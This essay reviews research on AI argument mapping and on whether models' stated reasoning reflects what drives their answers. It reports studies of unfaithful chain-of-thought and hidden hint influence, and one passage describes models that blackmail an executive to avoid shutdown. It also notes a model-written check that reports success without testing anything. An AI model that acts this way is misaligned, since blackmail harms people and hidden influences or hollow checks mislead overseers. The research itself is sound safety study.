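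Carelessness accounts for some of this disagreement, but much of it has other causes. *A Corpus of Deep Argumentative Structures as an Explanation to Argumentative Relations* (2017) had pairs of annotators explain why one statement supports or attacks another, then showed them the answers they had disagreed with. Of the 145 disagreements, 78 (54%) were judged "agreeable", mostly because the link had several reasonable readings or one annotator had made a small mistake. A model that departs from the human map may also have made an error or chosen a reading that another annotator would have accepted, and F1 doesn't distinguish the two. Once a model agrees with the annotators about as well as they agree with one another, a higher score may mean only that it has learned those annotators' habits.

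### From textbook arguments to long texts

*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that attempts all four tasks. It prompts a model to list the claims and pick the main conclusion, then to find the premises for that conclusion, the premises for those premises, and so on. In further prompts, the model decides which premises are linked, supplies unstated ones, and checks whether each objection is an undercut, which attacks an inference rather than a claim. The researchers tested the program on 42 textbook arguments, on average slightly longer than the memo.

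| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Finding the claims | F1 of 75.7% |
| Identifying the main conclusion | 92.5% correct |
| Linking the claims | 80.6% correct |
| Supplying unstated premises | 2.86 out of 3 |
| Recognizing undercuts | 2.90 out of 3 |
| Separating linked from independent premises | 2.85 out of 3 |

These are good results for short texts, though some are less impressive than they look. The figure for links covers only arguments in which the program and the textbook had at least two claims in common. Only eight arguments contained undercuts, and arguments that didn't need one got full marks on the rating scale. However, many of the mistakes in finding claims came from merging two sentences that the textbook had kept apart, and these may not be mistakes.

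On student essays, which are much longer, the program's F1 fell to 33% for claims and below 1% for links. A specially trained system that Morio and colleagues published in 2022 had scored 85% and 56%. Most of the drop comes from the scoring rule, which counts a claim only if it begins and ends at exactly the same character as the annotators' version. When Pirozelli and colleagues accepted claims that overlapped by about 60%, the F1 for claims rose to roughly 82%.

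The rule doesn't explain everything, however. The researchers also gave the program the annotators' own claims, so that it only had to classify and link them. Its F1 for links was then 52% on medical abstracts but still only 23% on the essays. The older system's 40% on the abstracts isn't a fair comparison, because that system had to find the claims itself. An official with a long report should therefore trust a model's list of claims more than the links it draws between them.

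One advantage of models for policy work is that they need no training on similar texts. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) used 481 pairs of arguments from the European Parliament, which three people with expertise in EU politics had labelled as support, attack or neither. Large reasoning models that had seen no examples did better on this new material than smaller models trained for the task. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) reports a similar advantage in macro F1 on student essays, but warns that mistakes about individual links carry over into the finished graph.

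A person can correct a model's links before they do any harm. In *ArgueMapper Assistant*, Lenz and Bergmann (2025) had three computer science students each map 15 news articles by hand and then 15 with a model's help. The average time fell from five minutes to four per thousand characters, while errors rose from 0.79 to 0.90. Practice may explain some of the time saved, because every student did the unassisted articles first. All three praised how the model picked out claims, but two called its links "not reliable", and they reported circular reasoning and groups of claims connected to nothing else. They also wanted it to extract too many claims rather than too few, since deleting a claim is easier than noticing a missing one. The study used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, which are now very old, so the students' advice probably applies to current models better than the time and error figures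 do.

Another approach is to train a model specifically to reconstruct arguments. *Argunauts Training Phase III* (2025) describes training a small open model with 8 billion parameters, using about 40 automatic checks as rewards. These checks cover the format, whether each box in a map corresponds to a marked passage, and whether a conclusion follows logically from its premises. The model began to reconstruct arguments informally after about four rounds of training and in formal logic after about twenty. It never learned to produce a logical reconstruction that matched its own markings on the text.

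The developer then gave the model an argument that school uniforms deter crime, with figures showing falls in assault, robbery and vandalism after schools introduced them. The model's reconstruction left out all the crime figures and had three premises, about bullying, belonging and social acceptance. When the developer asked for a premise to connect these to crime, the model added "A positive school environment contributes to a safer school environment". The result is tidier than the original argument but different from it. The developer concluded that better scores on the training tasks don't translate directly into better performance in conversation.

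### When the mapper repairs the argument

Many mappers routinely add connecting premises. *IntelliProof* (Eskandari Miandoab, Kowalyshyn and colleagues, 2026) presents an essay tool that suggests three unstated assumptions to strengthen the support between claims. These suggestions help a writer improve an essay, but an auditor needs to know how good the essay is without them.

A valid map is no evidence that the author argued well, because anyone can make any argument valid by adding the premise "If the other premises are true, so is the conclusion". *DeepA2* (Betz and Richardson, 2021) trained a small model to rewrite any text, even a fallacious one, as a valid argument. About 70% of the model's reconstructions were logically valid, and pooling the results of 16 different procedures gave a valid version of nearly every text in the paper's synthetic dataset.

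The memo gives no reason to believe F, that the agency would use the reports to get faults fixed. A mapper might fill the gap with "Agencies act on the reports they receive". If C is true, the agency will receive reports, so F follows, provided that acting on a report means getting the fault fixed. F then looks well supported on the map, even though the memo says nothing about agencies in general and the mapper's claim is doubtful, since some agencies file reports away and do nothing.

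The repair hasn't made F any more likely either. When premises guarantee a conclusion, the probability that they are all true can't be higher than the probability of the conclusion. The official put F at 0.7, so the probability that C and the new premise are both true is at most 0.7. If the official raised F to 0.9 after seeing the new box under it, B would rise from 0.569 to 0.68, even though the official had learned nothing about the agency.

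Researchers have tried to limit what a mapper may add to an argument. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators reconstruct missing premises according to standard patterns of argument, such as arguing from an action's consequences. The pattern determines which premises are allowed, and the paper calls logical entailment "only a mechanical completeness check". *ReviewScore* (2025) reconstructs criticisms from peer reviews of scientific papers. A solver program tests whether each reconstruction is logically valid, and a model then judges whether it still represents the reviewer's argument. If either test fails, the process repeats, up to ten times.

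In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026), the prompt for translating an argument into logic forbids the model to add premises or change their meaning. But an earlier prompt has already told it to add implicit premises, so the rule protects the reconstruction rather than the author's text. The author may reject even a plausible addition. Betz and Richardson acknowledge that their system can't check added premises against the author's broader convictions.

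Repair is still useful, because it shows what would have to be true for the argument to work. For example, Pirozelli and colleagues mapped an argument from a textbook that God must inspire beavers, since they build dams as well shaped as ours without centuries of accumulated knowledge. The program supplied the premise that if neither natural mechanisms nor cultural learning can explain what an animal builds, the explanation is divine inspiration. Readers can easily miss that premise in the original paragraph, but will find it very hard to accept once the map states it in its own box.

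The premise "Agencies act on the reports they receive" does the same for the memo, and turns a vague doubt about F into a question the official can investigate. After labelling the premise as supplied, the official should ask for one that would break the link. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) used DeepSeek v3.2 to generate one to three steps linking a premise to a claim, and used the same method for steps that contradict the claim or leave it unsupported. For F, a breaking premise might be "Agencies without extra staff leave most reports unread". If that is at least as believable as the supplied premise, F needs evidence before anyone relies on it.

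### Translating the argument into logic

VeriCoT, the logic checker that Feng and colleagues built, reports three kinds of failure. A step may contradict what came before, it may lack support in the documents or common sense, or the program may be unable to translate it into logic. Missing support was the most common. A solver applies the same check to every step, so it is well suited to catching a contradiction between pages 12 and 140 of a report, if the translation into logic is right.

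Nearly every reasoning text that VeriCoT approved passed only because VeriCoT added premises the text hadn't stated. When the researchers stopped it from adding premises, the share of texts that passed fell from 15% to 0.6% in tax law and from 25% to 2.9% in biomedicine. Another model judged most of the added common-sense premises acceptable (84% in tax law and 93% in biomedicine). When the researchers let the model that wrote the reasoning revise it after a failure, the pass rate in tax law rose by ten percentage points, but the share of correct answers rose only from 80% to 81%.

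A solver also can't check whether the formula means the same as the sentence. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) lists errors that a translation can contain and still pass: a changed comparison, an omitted requirement, a reversed implication or a property attached to the wrong thing. In the memo, B requires a fall of "at least a fifth". If the translator dropped those words, B would become the claim that repeat incidents will fall by some amount, which is much easier to derive from U, C and F. The inference would pass, and the check would not reveal the memo's most serious gap.

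Small changes in word order can do as much damage. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem from calculus that a continuous function on a compact set has a maximum, meaning there is a point where the function is at least as high as at every other point. If a translator swaps "there is" and "every", the formula means that for every point there is some point at least as high. This is trivially true, because each point is as high as itself. A computer can easily prove it, but that doesn't prove the theorem.

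Models seem to mistranslate an argument most often where it is wrong, which is where an auditor most needs an accurate translation. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that translates undergraduates' proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Experts judged the translation inaccurate for 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%), compared with 18 of 1,038 correct ones (2%). In 12 cases the student had made a small error, such as leaving out a transpose when multiplying matrices, and the program had silently corrected it. The prompt instructed the model to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong, but the faulty statement wouldn't compile, and the program kept revising it until it did.

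Newer models can repair a whole proof in this way. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultra to turn a short written proof into Lean. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof wrongly factorized this as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0. The model returned a correct Lean proof with the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The Lean proof passed the computer's check, which shows that the theorem is true, but the written proof is still wrong.

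The same paper compares the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. One estimate in the written proof is stronger than its closest counterpart in Lean, and the two versions derive their estimates by different methods. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean version doesn't verify the written proof, not that the written proof is mistaken. This gap may not matter to a mathematician who wants to know whether the theorem holds, but the official has a bigger problem, because a solver can only establish whether B follows from whatever premises the translator wrote down, not whether repeat incidents will really fall.

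One proposed remedy is to translate in both directions. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) translates a text into logic, back into plain language, and into logic again, then tests whether the two formal versions are equivalent. A mismatch is a clear warning, but a match proves less because a mistake in the first translation can carry through to the others. If the first translation drops "at least a fifth", the plain-language version and the second formula will lack it too. The plain-language version is probably the most useful part, since the official can compare it with the memo. LeanSide shows students a similar plain-language version of each step so they can check whether the program has interpreted it correctly.

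### Would a second run give the same map?

If a model drew a different map each time, the official couldn't rely on any one of them. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) measured this by extracting a graph three times from the same reasoning text. The overlap between two runs (the claims they shared, divided by all the claims in either) averaged 0.89 for texts by the model Kimi-K2 Thinking and 0.79 for texts by DeepSeek V3.2. With about 25 claims per graph, an overlap of 0.79 means that two runs shared roughly 22 claims and each had three that the other lacked. Two summary measures of the graph's structure varied by only 3% to 6%, but these could stay the same even if individual links moved.

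Court judgments gave less stable results. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model extracted the legal issues from 50 judgments twice. The two runs agreed with an F1 of 78.3% and had 63 issues in common, which implies about 80 issues in each run. Agreement between the model and human experts ranged from 72.7% to 83.6%, so the two runs differed from each other about as much as the model differed from the experts. A single comparison with a human map can therefore make a model look better or worse by chance.

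Researchers have said less about how much complete maps vary. Pirozelli and colleagues noticed "considerable variability" between runs but scored only one set of graphs per model. Anastasiou and De Liddo (2024), in *A Hybrid Human-AI Approach for Argument Map Creation From Transcripts*, gave three models the same transcript from the European Parliament. In the extracts they published, GPT-3.5 listed two positions about inflation, while Gemini Advanced listed two about the success of the euro and included no counter-arguments. This is one example from old models, but it shows how much two maps of the same transcript can differ.

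Disagreement between runs can be informative. Betz and Richardson found that an argument was more likely to be invalid when their procedures reconstructed it differently. The signal was weak, and simple classifiers that combined it with other features were only 10% more accurate than chance. With the memo, one run might add a premise about the agency's budget and another a premise about its legal powers. The official would then know that F needs support and that the memo doesn't specify what kind.

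Pirozelli and colleagues suggest generating several maps and choosing the most coherent. This suits a reader who wants to understand the best version of an argument, but it is risky in an audit, because the most coherent map may well be the one in which the model has made the most repairs to the argument. It would be safer for the official to compare the maps with the text and start with the one that has the fewest premises added by the model, even if that map shows no support for F.

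## Does a map of a model's stated reasoning show what produced its answer?

Suppose the official accurately maps the reasoning text that the model wrote before the memo. The map shows the model concluding that repeat incidents will fall because developers would comply and the agency would act. But the map would look the same if the model had settled on the rule as soon as it read the minister's request, in which case C and F would have had nothing to do with the recommendation.

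Researchers try to tell these cases apart by changing the text. A model writes one word at a time, and each word depends on the question and on everything written so far. Researchers can therefore remove a sentence, let the model continue, and check whether later sentences or the answer change.

### Deleting one sentence

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can predict the results of such deletions. They took reasoning texts by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 easy school maths problems. For each target sentence, they deleted one earlier sentence and had the model write the target again. The model always chose the most likely next word, so chance couldn't cause a difference. Another model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences from 0 to 10. The researchers counted 2 or less as a change and 8 or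 more as no change, and left out scores in between.

Eighty people with degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question showed a target sentence, four earlier sentences, and the sentence the model wrote instead of the target when one of the four was deleted. Exactly one of the four changed the target when deleted. Levy and colleagues report that participants chose the right one 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Nobody scored above 48%, and those with a scientific or technical background did no better than the rest. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed, the most popular answer was right only 40% of the time.

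These scores are very low, but deletion may not measure what a reader means by "depends on". In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader asked which sentence it depends on would naturally choose the earlier one that gives the length of each sprint. By the deletion test, the correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because when that sentence was deleted, the model started working out what to find first.

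The reader's choice would be correct on an argument map, because the earlier sentence does support the later one. Deleting that earlier sentence changed nothing, presumably because the model could still read the length in the question. The deletion test identified the sentence that affected what the model wrote next, which is a different relation from support. The test also never offered the sentence immediately before the target as a choice, and it didn't measure whether any deletion changed the final answer. On Qwen3's texts, participants scored 21%, slightly worse than guessing, so judging by support may have led them away from the right choice.

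The study is therefore weak evidence that people misunderstand what an answer depends on. It is better evidence against reading the arrows in a map as causes, because people couldn't tell which deletion would change the target even when plainly asked.

Deleting a sentence can also fail to show that it matters. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports little success with changing one step at a time, and attributes this to the model's ability to recover the answer from its other steps. Likewise, if a memo gives two reasons that are each sufficient for its conclusion, deleting either one can leave the conclusion unchanged.

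### Sampling the reasoning many times

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, had a model rewrite its reasoning from a chosen point instead of deleting a sentence. They ran 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it, and from the second set they used only those in which the replacement meant something different. They then compared the final answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

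Importance = Σ *p*(*a*) × ln[*p*(*a*) / *q*(*a*)]

Here *p*(*a*) is the share of runs that end in answer *a* without the sentence, and *q*(*a*) is the share with it. Suppose the reasoning behind the memo includes "This agency has acted on such reports before". If 90% of runs with that sentence recommend the rule and 60% of runs without it do, the sentence's importance is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. If the shares were 63% and 60%, its importance would be only 0.002.

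The researchers applied this to a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on ten hard maths problems, using one correct and one incorrect solution to each. Sentences that stated a plan, or expressed doubt and went back over earlier work, affected the answer more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by reasoning that five digits at four bits each make 20. The chance of a correct answer fell steadily until sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal first. That led it to 19, which is correct because the leading 6 needs only three bits. An older method, which interrupts the model and forces an immediate answer, misses the importance of sentence 13 because the model hasn't yet done the calculation that follows from it.

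An argument map would probably leave out sentence 13, because a decision to convert a number isn't a premise. The reasoning behind a memo could contain a similar sentence. If the model writes "I'll set out the case for the rule", that plan might determine the recommendation before any premise appears, but a mapper would leave it out as a remark about procedure.

Bogdan and colleagues also measured links between sentences by blocking the model's access to one sentence and recording how its predictions for later words changed. The results correlated with those from resampling in 19 of 20 solutions, but the average correlation was only 0.20. The researchers consider this substantial because the two methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. Still, causal maps of the same text made with the two methods would often differ in which links are strong.

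Another problem with resampling is that the model may drop an idea and then restate it a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared, counted the attempts, and only then measured the effect on the outcome. In the scenario they studied, an AI assistant at a fictional company is about to be shut down and finds emails revealing that the executive responsible for the shutdown is having an affair. They used 20 reasoning texts that ended in blackmail from each of four models.

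Some of these texts contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These sentences disappeared after one to four attempts to remove them, and their absence made almost no difference to the outcome (an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences in which a model planned the blackmail mattered more. A reader mapping a text with such survival statements would probably still record self-preservation as the motive. Macar and colleagues tested only the text, so they don't treat the small effect as proof that self-preservation played no part inside the models.

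A map of a single run can't show how often the model reaches a different answer. If 60 of 100 runs recommend the reporting rule and 40 reject it, a map of one of the 60 doesn't show the other 40. It also can't show whether a reason made a difference, because that requires runs in which the reason is missing. Inserting a handwritten sentence into the text is a poor substitute for those runs. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten insertions had no visible effect on the nearby text 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for sentences the model had produced itself at that point. An official who inserted "The agency has no staff" might see no effect and wrongly conclude that F was irrelevant.

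The main drawback is the amount of computation required. The solutions in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences, so 100 runs per sentence comes to more than 14,000 runs for an average solution.

Researchers still disagree about how much of a model's stated reasoning affects its answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models often switch abruptly from passing guesses to a stable answer well before the reasoning ends, and that later steps don't change the probability of that answer. Stopping at the switch shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with negligible loss of accuracy. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) tested stated steps by altering the model's internal representation of them, and found that they mostly did affect the answer. In Qwen3-4B this held even as problems got harder, while the smaller Qwen3-1.7B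 relied on its steps less. In one comparison, editing the text instead gave a score 11 points higher, so tests that only edit the text may exaggerate how much a model uses its steps.

The two findings are compatible if the steps before the switch produce the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning text tends to be faithful when the model can't perform well without it. A model probably can't do a long calculation without writing it down, but it may be able to decide whether to recommend a reporting rule without writing anything. The memo's reasoning text therefore deserves less trust than a solution to a maths problem.

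### Influences that the text leaves out

Resampling a sentence can't directly test an influence that appears nowhere in the text. Researchers look for such influences by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B, and checking whether the model's reasoning text acknowledges that the hint mattered. *CRoS* (2026) uses hints that point to a wrong answer, on questions the model gets right without them. Among the questions on which the model switches to the hinted answer, the score is the percentage for which the text acknowledges the hint's influence. For example, a model that switches on 40 questions scores 25% if its text acknowledges the influence on 10 of them.

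In 2025, Anthropic tested how often models acknowledge in their stated reasoning that they used a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Young then tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. Their rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Newer models can do much better than the 2025 figures, but these results don't cover the current models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

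The percentages depend on how the texts are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Classification is difficult partly because a text can mention a hint without stating that the model followed it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) warns that checks for particular words can mislead, and argues that a text can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

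A model's finished answer usually reveals less about what influenced it than the reasoning text does. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young examined 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of these cases. In 11.8% of them, the influence appeared in neither the answer nor the reasoning text. An official who maps only the finished memo may overlook an influence that the model mentioned in its reasoning text.

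Macar and colleagues studied how a hint affects a model's answer when the model's reasoning doesn't mention it. They found 40 questions on which a hint made a model more likely to choose a wrong answer, and for each they picked a reasoning text that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They gave the same model the question without the hint, added the opening sentences of the text, and let it continue. The more of the text they supplied, the more often the model reached the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. With a hint, the model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often, so it was probably reconsidering less.

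They call this "nudged reasoning". The text does help produce the answer, since it leads even a model that wasn't given the hint to the same answer, but it leaves out why the model reasoned that way. An auditor looking for one false sentence might not find any. In the memo's case, the minister's preference could have made the model slightly more likely to recall successful reporting rules and slightly less likely to question them, and every box in the map might still be reasonable.

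Comparing many texts reveals the bias. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates whose résumés were identical apart from names suggesting different ethnicities and genders. In the comparison between names suggesting Black women and white men, differences in which kinds of sentence appeared in the reasoning accounted for an average of 77.5% of the names' effect on decisions across eight résumés, and the result was statistically significant for five of them.

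The official can make a similar comparison without any reasoning text by requesting the memo 50 times with the minister's preference in the prompt and 50 times without it. Suppose that with the preference, 45 memos recommend the rule and 3 include the objection that inspections would be cheaper, while without it, 30 recommend the rule and 20 include the objection. The official would then know that the preference affects the advice and which objection it tends to remove, even if no memo mentions the minister.

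### Making the map decide

Another approach is to build a system in which a map determines the answer. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) call such systems ArgLLMs in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*. The model writes one argument for a claim and one against it, then scores each from 0 to 1. A fixed rule combines the scores, and the system accepts the claim if the result is above 0.5. In a deeper version, the model also writes an argument for and an argument against each of the first two.

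The rule is called DF-QuAD. The claim starts with a base score, *v*₀. The strengths of its supporters combine into *s* = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…, and those of its attackers combine into *a* in the same way. The final strength of the claim is:

- *v*₀ + (1 − *v*₀)(*s* − *a*) if the supporters are at least as strong as the attackers
- *v*₀ − *v*₀(*a* − *s*) if the attackers are stronger

In a map with three nodes, the claim that the government should adopt the reporting rule starts at 0.5. The argument for it, that repeat incidents would fall, scores 0.8, and the argument against it, that inspections would achieve the same for less, scores 0.6. The difference is 0.2, so the claim's final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the system recommends the rule. If an official who knows about inspections raises the score of the argument against the rule to 0.9, the claim's strength becomes 0.5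 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, and the system rejects the rule. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a web tool in which people can make such changes with a slider or add their own arguments. Freedman and colleagues prove that raising the score of an argument against a claim can never strengthen the claim.

DF-QuAD treats reasons as independent, which is wrong for linked premises. If claim B starts at 0.5 and has C (0.8) and F (0.7) as separate supporters, their combined support is 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.94, which gives B a strength of 0.97. If the official learns that F is false and sets it to 0, B falls only to 0.90, whereas in the Bayesian network it fell to 0.17. Linked premises should therefore go into a single argument.

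Freedman and colleagues compared ArgLLMs with ordinary prompting on sets of 500 claims, half of them true. These are the results for the simplest maps with two OpenAI models that are now old.

| Model and type of claim | Direct question | Step-by-step reasoning | Map, claim starts at 0.5 | Map, model scores the claim first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, common misconceptions | 78% | 79% | 74% | 81% |
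| GPT-4o mini, multi-step questions | 77% | 75% | 66% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini, medicine | 74% | 72% | 62% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, medicine | 85% | 85% | 74% | 83% |

When the verdict depends only on the arguments, ArgLLMs' accuracy is 4 to 12 points lower than when the model is asked directly. The researchers' conclusion that ArgLLMs perform about as well as step-by-step reasoning is true of the last column, where the model has already judged the claim before the arguments are taken into account.

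The paper's example has the same weakness. For the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works, the supporting argument scores 0.85, the attacking argument scores 0.70, and the claim's final strength is 0.75. Working backwards through the rule gives a base score of about 0.71, which is high enough for the system to have accepted the claim without any arguments. The map doesn't explain where that base score came from.

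*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) extends the method to decisions with many options. In its system, ArgEval, a model reads official guidelines and builds one general map for each option, recording the conditions under which each argument applies. For a particular case, a program removes the arguments that don't apply and runs DF-QuAD on the rest. A correction to the general map carries over to later cases, so a ministry that corrected "Agencies act on the reports they receive" would not have to correct it again in the next memo that used the same map.

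The researchers tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using 360 invented patients and nine treatments. The best of 16 versions agreed with labels based on an oncologist's rules 88.2% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the better of two models prompted directly. It also needed far less computation. But agreement ranged from 44% to 88% across the versions, so a user who chose the wrong settings would do much worse than someone who prompted the model directly. The scoring was also lenient. For example, a strength of 0.4 counted as correct for both "maybe recommended" and "not recommended".

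Both papers describe their maps as faithful explanations. This is true of the final calculation, since anyone can work out the verdict by hand from the scores of 0.8 and 0.6. But the same kind of model that wrote the memo also writes the arguments and chooses the scores, and the map doesn't show why it chose 0.8 rather than 0.6. If the minister's preference raised the first score or kept a strong attacking argument out of the map, DF-QuAD would still combine the biased inputs correctly. Only the calculation is certain to come out the same way twice, because the model may write different arguments on another run. The official should therefore vary the wording of the request here too, and compare the scores as well as the verdicts.

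### Checking the evidence instead

Bowers and Ludäscher argue in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures* that AI systems should supply evidence people can check without trusting the system, and that trust in an answer should rest on this evidence rather than on an account of how the model reached it. They prefer evidence that is much easier to check than to produce.

One example is the claim that *N* = 474,397,531 is prime. Claude first ran a short program and answered yes, which required the user to trust the program. It then produced a Pratt certificate, which consists of the prime factors of *N* − 1 (2 × 3 × 5 × 251³) and a second number *w*, called a witness. If *w*^(*N* − 1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *N*, and *w*^((*N* − 1)/*p*) does not for any of the prime factors *p*, then *N* is prime, however the model found *w*.

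Their second example is closer to a policy memo. In *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer*, the US Supreme Court considered whether a woman could sue a hotel for leaving accessibility information off its website, even though she never meant to stay there. Claude turned 164 pages of legal briefs into a graph with 40 arguments, 52 attacks and 40 supports. A reader can compare each argument with the briefs, and a program can confirm that every link connects two arguments in the graph. These checks don't establish who is right about the law, and Claude noted that legal accuracy needed an expert.

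The evidence also needs more careful checking than it may seem to. Claude wrote a program to verify the graph, but the program prints a message that the briefs are in a consistent order without comparing any dates. An official who saw only the row of tick marks would think the program had tested the order. Bowers and Ludäscher invite readers to decide whether the check can be trusted.

For a single memo, their position is largely right, since the official can check U and C against independent records. But no certificate can establish B, or that the fall would be worth the cost. Checking the supplied evidence also doesn't reveal what the model left out. The official can reduce the risk of missing something by asking someone else to write the case against the rule, which doesn't require knowing anything about the model's internal process.

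Checkable evidence is less useful to a government deciding whether to rely on the model for its next fifty memos, because each memo could cite accurate records and still favour whatever the minister already wanted.

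## Can a model name the cruxes of its own conclusions?

Requesting the same memo a hundred times can reveal what affects a model's advice, but it would be much quicker to ask the model which questions could change its recommendation. If its answer is accurate, the official can investigate only those questions.

Reber and colleagues tested whether models can accurately name the cruxes of their own conclusions. They ran a model many times on the same question and compared the runs, which they call rollouts. They define a crux as a sub-question whose answer differs between rollouts and might have changed the conclusion. Suppose that in some rollouts on the reporting rule, the model assumes that the agency has enough staff to follow up the reports, and in others it assumes that the agency doesn't. The agency's staffing is then a crux for the model.

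### Asking in advance, reading one rollout, or comparing many

The simplest way to find a model's cruxes is to ask it in advance which questions its rollouts will disagree on. Another is to take one finished rollout and extract the factual premises its conclusion depends on. The most thorough is to compare every pair of rollouts and list the factual questions on which they disagree, which takes 36 comparisons for nine rollouts and 435 for thirty. Reber and colleagues treated the pairwise results as the model's real cruxes and checked how well the other two methods matched them.

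The researchers used two sets of forecasts. The first covered 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether the parent company of Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy before May 2026. GPT-5 nano forecast each event about 30 times, searching the web separately each time. GPT-5.4 named the cruxes in advance from the question alone, which put it at a disadvantage because GPT-5 nano could use facts it found online. In the Frontier forecasts, for example, GPT-5 nano cited the restructuring of a rival airline and Frontier's score on an index of bankruptcy risk.

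The other set, 59 games in an American college basketball tournament, removes this difference. A model wrote three scouting reports on each team beforehand, with no web searches after that. GPT-5.4 nano named the cruxes in advance after reading all the reports on both teams, then forecast each game nine times, reading only one report on each team each time. A smaller difference remains, because two rollouts can disagree about a fact that only one of them has read. The reports on Iowa State even gave different records for its season. A model that reads all three reports might not expect this kind of disagreement.

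The same crux can be worded in different ways, so a small model scored how similar each pair of cruxes was, and an algorithm grouped similar ones into clusters. Two cruxes were meant to count as the same if settling one would settle the other. The overlap between two lists is the share of clusters that contain cruxes from both. A crux with no match forms its own cluster, which lowers the overlap however good the lists are. The researchers therefore also calculated the overlap after shuffling the labels for which list each crux came from.

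Suppose the list made in advance has two cruxes about developers' compliance, and comparing rollouts yields two about the agency's staffing. The four cruxes form two clusters, one for each list, so the overlap is 0%. If the labels showing which list each crux came from are shuffled, four of the six possible assignments put cruxes from both lists in each cluster, so the shuffled baseline is 67%. An overlap below the baseline means that the two lists tend to cover different topics. It doesn't mean that the model would have done better by guessing, because the baseline reuses cruxes that the rollouts produced.

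### How well the lists matched

The cruxes named in advance overlapped with the real ones less than the baseline for every model.

| Forecasts | Forecasting model | Cruxes compared from each list | Overlap | Shuffled baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | GPT-5.4 nano | 25 | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Basketball | Qwen3 32B | 25 | 38.3% | 52.3% |
| Basketball | Gemma 4 31B | up to 12 | 14.4% | 30.3% |
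| Basketball | gpt-oss 120B | up to 12 | 11.5% | 18.6% |
| Metaculus | GPT-5 nano | 25 | 39.9% | 70.9% |

Each overlap can be compared only with its own baseline, because both depend on how many cruxes a model writes and how closely those cruxes cluster. With GPT-5.4 nano, the overlap was below its baseline in 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 Metaculus events.

Part of the mismatch is that the predicted cruxes are less specific than the actual ones. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model predicted that its forecasts would disagree about whether free throws would be decisive, but one actual disagreement was about whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Only 32% of the basketball cruxes named in advance stated a specific value, compared with 91% of those from the rollouts. When Reber and colleagues asked for specific cruxes, 97% stated a value, but the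 overlap stayed at about 17%, and its gap from the baseline narrowed by a third only because the baseline fell.

Models were only about one percentage point better at predicting the cruxes of their own forecasts than those of another model's. An official who wants a list of cruxes in advance could therefore ask almost any model of similar quality.

Naming cruxes after reading one finished rollout worked better. In basketball, these cruxes had an overlap of 18.8%, against a baseline of 25.1%, after the researchers removed comparisons involving that rollout. But the dozen or so cruxes matched only 29% of the real ones. On Metaculus, the cruxes from a single rollout did about as well as the baseline and matched 83% of the real ones, but the algorithm had sorted each event's cruxes into only about five broad clusters, so most cruxes matched something.

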